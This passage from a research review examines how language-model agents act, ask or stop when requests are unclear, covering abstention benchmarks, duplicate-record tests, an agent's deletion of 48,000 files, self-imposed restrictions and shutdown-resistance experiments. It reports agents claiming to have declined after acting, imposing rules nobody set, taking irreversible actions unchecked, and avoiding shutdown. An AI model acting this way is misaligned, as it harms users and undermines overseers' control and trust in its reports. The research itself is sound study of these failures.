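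Disagreement between reward models can't reveal an error that they all share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding an amount to a response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every model's error. All the scores stay the same, so they can't be used to tell which version is true. If all the models overrate luxury equally, they will agree about the expensive hotel, and even the strictest rule for combining their scores will approve it.

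Developers therefore need outside evidence of quality. Answer keys can provide it in mathematics, but many questions about what people want have no answer key. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside judges from different model families and found that the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

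## What language-model agents do when a request is unclear

A language-model agent reads a request, uses tools to search records or change bookings and files, and decides after each result what to do next. It doesn't usually keep an explicit list of candidate reward functions, so researchers can't look up how uncertain it is about what the user wants. They can only observe whether it acts, asks or stops. In 2026 several groups observed agents on tasks whose right response they knew in advance. Most of these tests concern facts the agent could look up, or mix such facts with preferences only the user can state.

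### Tasks that an agent should not carry out

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks produced by an automated process. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task but refuse or ask about the other, which differs in a single detail that makes acting wrong, such as a missing name or a broken tool. The tasks run in simulated environments where the agent can cancel flights or send money, and the researchers check both what it did and what it told the user.

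A model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0, and one that chooses at random would score at most 25 per cent on average. Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4. The average was 45.7.

Most models were better at acting than at holding back. On average, the models succeeded on 80.6 per cent of tasks that called for action and 59.1 per cent of tasks that called for holding back. Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap, with success rates of 91.7 and 43.6 per cent. Only Claude Opus 4.7 was better at holding back, succeeding on 79.0 per cent of those tasks and 76.5 per cent of the tasks that called for action.

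The table averages the 17 models' scores for each kind of problem.

| Problem in the task | Pairs handled correctly | Who or what could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A needed tool doesn't exist | 67% | the list of tools |
| A tool fails | 56% | the tool's response |
| A risk appears during the work | 55% | the records, then the user |
| The request lacks a detail | 51% | the user |
| The request is ambiguous | 39% | the user |
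| The action has high stakes | 36% | the user's approval |
| The request contradicts itself | 33% | the user |
| Sources disagree | 28% | further evidence |

Missing details, ambiguity and contradictions are the problems most like uncertainty about preferences. Models handled all three worse than they handled missing tools, but they did worst when sources disagreed, which is a factual problem.

The models were no more careful with actions than with reports. They held back correctly on 58.5 per cent of tasks that involved an action, such as deleting a file, and on 61.8 per cent of tasks that only required a report. An agent that weighed the value of asking a question, as Good's theorem suggests, would have been more careful with actions, because mistakes there do more harm.

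In one task, a user wants to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. In 2.6 per cent of runs that called for restraint, the agent went ahead and then told the user it had declined. When the warning sign appeared only during the work, 74 per cent of the agents that failed had already seen it in a tool's output, so better access to information wouldn't have prevented many of the failures.

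The newest models in this test were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Newer versions were not always better at recognising when to stop. Claude and Gemini models improved by 13 and 22 points between generations, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got worse at it even as they completed tasks better.

### When a search shows only one record

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that rest on a false assumption. For example, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, but two reservations match that name. Under the paper's standard, the agent may cancel one only if it has seen that no other reservation matches, if the user has said which one to cancel, or if it discloses its uncertainty while the user can still undo the cancellation. This standard applies however unlikely a second match is, unlike the rule that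 weighs the value of a question against the burden of asking it.

They tested 36 earlier agents on 16 tasks of this kind and changed only the search results. They also ran the most important conditions on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The table shows how often the agents went ahead with the irreversible action.

| What exists, and what the search returns | Earlier agents | Newest models |
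|---|---|---|
| One match, shown | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two matches, both shown | 20% | 0% |
| Two matches, one shown with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two matches, one shown with a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two matches, one shown with no warning | 79% | 93–100% |

The earlier agents often acted even though the search result showed that a second record existed. Most could report the record count correctly when asked separately, but most of those still acted in at least a quarter of their runs. The newest models always opened the second record when they saw the count, and then never acted. More reasoning had a similar effect on one earlier model, gpt-oss-120b, which opened the second record less than 10 per cent of the time at low effort and more than 90 per cent at high effort.

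The last row shows a limit that better reasoning can't remove. If the agent sees the same thing whether one or two records match, it must act equally often in both cases until it asks a question. An instruction to be cautious can make it act less often, but this includes cases where only one record matches. Zhao and colleagues tried such an instruction with the earlier agents. When the search showed one match and gave no warning, each agent's rate of acting differed by no more than 9 points between cases with one matching record and cases with two.

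A user's false claim can also change how often agents act. In another set of tasks, the user asks the agent to delete a folder and says it is empty, but the folder's record shows one item. Agents made such deletions in 28 per cent of runs when the user made the false claim and in 67 per cent when the user said nothing about the contents, apparently because the claim gave them something to check. But when the user claimed that only one reservation matched, although the search had counted two, the share of runs in which agents acted rose from 65 to 78 per cent.

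Zhao and colleagues modified tau-bench, a standard test in which agents handle requests from a shop's customers, to measure the harm in a more realistic setting. They added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the person making the request. The test's search tool returns only the first match. When the other customer came first, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in 23 per cent of conversations, or 26 per cent if the user could supply a street address. Two of the newest models, tested on 40 of the 87 tasks, did so in about one conversation in five.

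The next table shows the results for the earlier agents when the user knows the address.

| Search tool | Wrong account changed | Other customer's data revealed | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First match only, other customer first | 26% | 92% | 12% |
| First match only, average of both orders | 13% | 46% | 38% |
| All matches, average of both orders | 4% | 30% | 55% |
| No account until the street matches | 0% | 0% | 67% |

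When only one customer matched, the agents completed 66 per cent of tasks, so the street check did not make them less useful. The check works because the two accounts have different street addresses. A less specific question may not help. The two newest models made 14 changes to the wrong account after raising a doubt with the user, and ten of these followed an answer that didn't distinguish the accounts.

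These are mostly mistakes about facts, since the user's wishes about their own account are clear. The conditions are also unusual. No two customers in the original test share a name and zip code. Zhao and colleagues examined real search tools, and nearly all of those that limit their results without warning still return at least ten records, so they would normally show both customers.

### Forty-eight thousand deleted files

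An agent can understand what a user wants and still destroy their work. In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted about 48,000 working files. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in the TechRadar article *'I broke something'* that the deletion took just over 100 seconds.

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) gives more of the developer's account. The developer had told the agent to copy some files, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The agent completed 10 of 11 jobs without trouble. The last job required rebuilding a test environment that contained 614 Windows folders that were pointers to the developer's working files. While clearing out the old environment, the agent treated the pointers as ordinary folders and followed them. It deleted about 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which it was supposed to delete. It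 also destroyed the file history stored in Git, the version-control system developers use to restore earlier work. It then told the developer to stop and read its message, because it had broken something.

The developer's preference was explicit, and nothing in the account suggests that the agent misread it. The agent was wrong about where the folders led. Asking for permission might not have helped, because a developer who thought the old test environment contained only copies would probably have agreed to delete it. The agent needed to check the folders, just as the agents in the retail test needed a search that revealed the second customer.

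### Restrictions that nobody imposed

Agents can also fail because they wrongly believe they must wait. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had six systems act as personal assistants in eight simulated households and workplaces. Each simulation covered 60 days and contained 24 problems that the assistant had to find for itself, such as an insurer listing a premium as unpaid when the bank had a receipt. The assistant could read records, contact people, request approval and carry out what the user had authorised.

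Over three runs, the systems solved between 23.6 and 61.6 per cent of the problems. Zhang and colleagues looked for the main cause of each of 1,936 failures, excluding those that resulted only from genuine limits. Missing information accounted for 30.2 per cent and poor choice of action for 21.3 per cent. In 18.9 per cent, the agent restricted itself without basis in the task. For another 21.3 per cent, the record didn't show a specific cause.

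In one run, an office rejected a rent-review request from Alibaba's Qwen model because the evidence didn't match the required procedure. The model guessed that a second record was missing and saved a note to try again when that record appeared. Five days later it was still waiting, although nobody had asked for a second record. Like the misspecified assistants described earlier, the model had accepted a false explanation, but here it did too little as a result.

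Self-restriction caused 29.8 per cent of Qwen's failures, 23.4 per cent of Claude Fable 5.1's and only 2.4 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-6 Astra ran in a different software setup from the other five models, so the model itself may not account for the whole difference. The results for Claude Fable 5.1 show that the problem isn't confined to older models.

Some agents treated a ban on making commitments as a ban on asking questions. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of this mistake by giving Qwen3-Max a false note that it mustn't contact anyone. In one version of the test, the model made a permitted inquiry in 5 of 60 attempts with the note, and in 8 of 60 with a reworded note that meant the same thing. When they corrected the note to say that the model could ask but not commit, it inquired in all 60. It never contacted the person concerned in 360 attempts where a real rule forbade it,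 so the correction didn't simply make it ignore rules.

Most of these problems concern facts, deadlines and permissions. Only 35 of the 192 depend on someone's preference or on a decision by several people, but these were harder to finish. They made up 18.2 per cent of the problems but, among the five systems with a common setup, 60.6 per cent of the cases where an agent took a suitable action and still didn't solve the problem.

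### Instructions and outside checks

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that the way developers score agents encourages guessing. On many tests, an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets full marks, while one that stops to ask may run out of steps and get none.

One study tested whether agents act when they should stop, and whether they stop unnecessarily. It used 120 scenarios in which an agent should stop and 24 in which the user had supplied everything it needed, including approval. The agents managed employee records or computer systems. Each of seven models ran with no special instruction, with a written instruction to be careful, and with a check outside the model. The check intercepts each action, looks for missing details, confirms the state of the system, and uses a separate language model to judge whether the user has approved.

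In each cell, the first figure is how often the agent stopped when it should have, and the second is how often it finished an authorised task.

| Model | No instruction | Careful instruction | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 71% | 78% / 79% | 90% / 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |

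The instruction made GPT-4o almost useless because the model kept asking users to confirm what they had already approved. The same instruction improved GPT-5.4-mini on both measures, so a developer can't predict from one model how a cautious prompt will affect another. Small differences in the second figure mean little, because there were only 24 authorised tasks and each one shifts the figure by about 4 points.

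The outside check brought all seven models to between 87.5 and 91 per cent on the dangerous scenarios. Like Carey's proposed shutdown module, it doesn't rely on the agent to recognise its own mistake. But someone has to specify in advance which details each tool requires and which actions need approval. The scenarios also concern missing information and authority more than taste. A check for required fields would make sure that Alice's assistant had a hotel and a date, but it wouldn't reveal that she wants a window that opens.

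### Asking when the agent reports uncertainty

An agent might report low confidence because a task is difficult or because the request is unclear, but asking the user helps only in the second case. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore had agents rate both their confidence in the next action and their uncertainty about the request at each step. Uncertainty about the request ranged from 0 if the user had specified everything to 1 if critical details were missing, and the agent had to ask the user for clarification if it was 0.5 or more.

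Matsnev tested this on five models, using shopping and household tasks, and removed details from half of the requests. For example, a shopper who wanted a black leather item might mention only the type of product and the price. If the agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the original version and continued. Of the language-model experiments described here, this one comes closest to testing uncertainty about preferences.

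The results use a score called F1, which is high only if an agent asks about most of the unclear requests and few of the clear ones. On the household tasks, the average score was 0.68, 73 per cent higher than with a single confidence figure. On the shopping tasks it was only about 0.46, and the models differed greatly. GLM-4.7 asked for clarification on 83 per cent of the incomplete requests, while GPT-5.1 did so on 11 per cent, and nearly three-quarters of GPT-5.1's questions were about requests that were already complete.

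Reporting the extra figure slightly reduced the average success rate across five sets of tasks, from 28.6 per cent with the simplest method to 27.0 per cent with Matsnev's. Some agents spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was clear and little on what to do. GPT-5.1 remained overconfident on every set of tasks with every method, which agrees with Lin and colleagues' results on longer runs. The threshold is also fixed, so it does not change with the stakes.

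The agent could instead refer uncertain decisions to a stronger model. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a small language model chooses each action, and a larger one takes over when the probabilities the small model assigned to its own words suggest it was unsure. On simulated household tasks, Qwen3-80B succeeded 68 per cent of the time alone and about 81 per cent when it could defer to GPT-5.2, which achieved 78 per cent alone. Passing steps to GPT-5.2 at random gave 77 per cent, so part of the improvement came from using the larger model more often.

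The smaller model needed to defer only about 15 per cent of decisions to match the larger model's performance. This shows that a language model's uncertainty can help identify decisions it is likely to get wrong. But the instructions in these tasks state the goal, so the larger model helps by being more skilled. It would have no more information than the smaller one about whether Alice wants to pay for a better room.

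Neither experiment used the newest models. Matsnev's set included GPT-5.1, and the strongest model in the deferral test was GPT-5.2.

### An assistance game in Minecraft

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) suggest in *AssistanceZero* that the usual training discourages models from asking questions. Raters judge single responses, so a model gets a higher reward for an answer that looks complete than for a request for details. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained an assistant by solving an assistance game.

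In one assistance game, an assistant that is not a language model helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. Only the person can see the plan, so the assistant learns about it from what the person builds. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each wrong change. More than 10⁴⁰⁰ plans are possible, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

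With a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and lost points. The reward also depended on the person's actions, which made it hard for the assistant to tell when it had helped. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore built AssistanceZero, which separates prediction from choosing actions. It trains a neural network to predict the person's actions and the rewards, then uses those predictions to search through possible plans before it acts.

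AssistanceZero was tested with simulated people on houses it hadn't seen in training. A simulated person working alone completed 70.8 per cent of the house with 200 block changes. With AssistanceZero, the pair completed 79.8 per cent and the person made 158 changes. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one example, the assistant built the walls too high, and after the player removed a single block, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

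This is direct evidence that an agent can act usefully while it is still uncertain about a person's goal, even when the number of possible goals is enormous. But a wrong block in this game loses only one point and the player can remove it, so it is sensible to act first and accept correction. The experiment doesn't show how such an assistant would handle a purchase it couldn't reverse. The assistant also depends on a good model of how people build. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several such models and warn that an assistant that misunderstands how people communicate may do badly with real users. They propose adapting the method to language models, for example to help programmers.

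### When an order to shut down conflicts with a task

Users sometimes give two instructions that can't both be followed, and the agent has to guess which matters more. Thorstad describes a test in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown and continued with the problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Thorstad doubts that such tests establish a catastrophic danger.

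When Schlatter and colleagues instructed models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Adding that the model should comply even if this interrupted its work reduced Grok 4's rate only to 67 per cent. The rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda studied a similar test in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They used a stricter measure, counting a model as compliant only if its next move was to trigger the shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied 7 per cent of the time with no advance warning and 84 per cent when the user had told it to allow shutdown. When it failed to comply, its written reasoning showed it trying to finish the problems or save its answers, and often considering whether getting past the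 shutdown was the real puzzle.

The researchers then told the model that shutdown took priority over the problems, and that it should keep requesting the next problem. Compliance rose to 100 per cent in 1,000 runs, and stayed there when they said the model would be wiped and replaced. With the same instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. All three models also complied under the original, less explicit wording if the shutdown order came after they had finished the problems.

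Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models misjudged the user's priorities and that the test provides little evidence of a drive to survive. They didn't test Grok 4, and they acknowledge that resistance might return in a different environment. The strongest models in both studies date from 2025, so the results don't show how the GPT-6 models or Claude Opus 5.5 would behave.

A commenter on their post objected that ambiguity doesn't explain everything, because a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task is already reasoning as Omohundro predicted. On this view, the model obeys the clearer order only because it gives instructions more weight for now, and developers can't write an explicit instruction against every harmful step that would help with a task. Another commenter replied that an attempt to finish the user's particular task is enough to explain the results, without any general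 tendency to stay on. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, since both predict that the model will resist shutdown when the priority is unclear and comply when the user states it.
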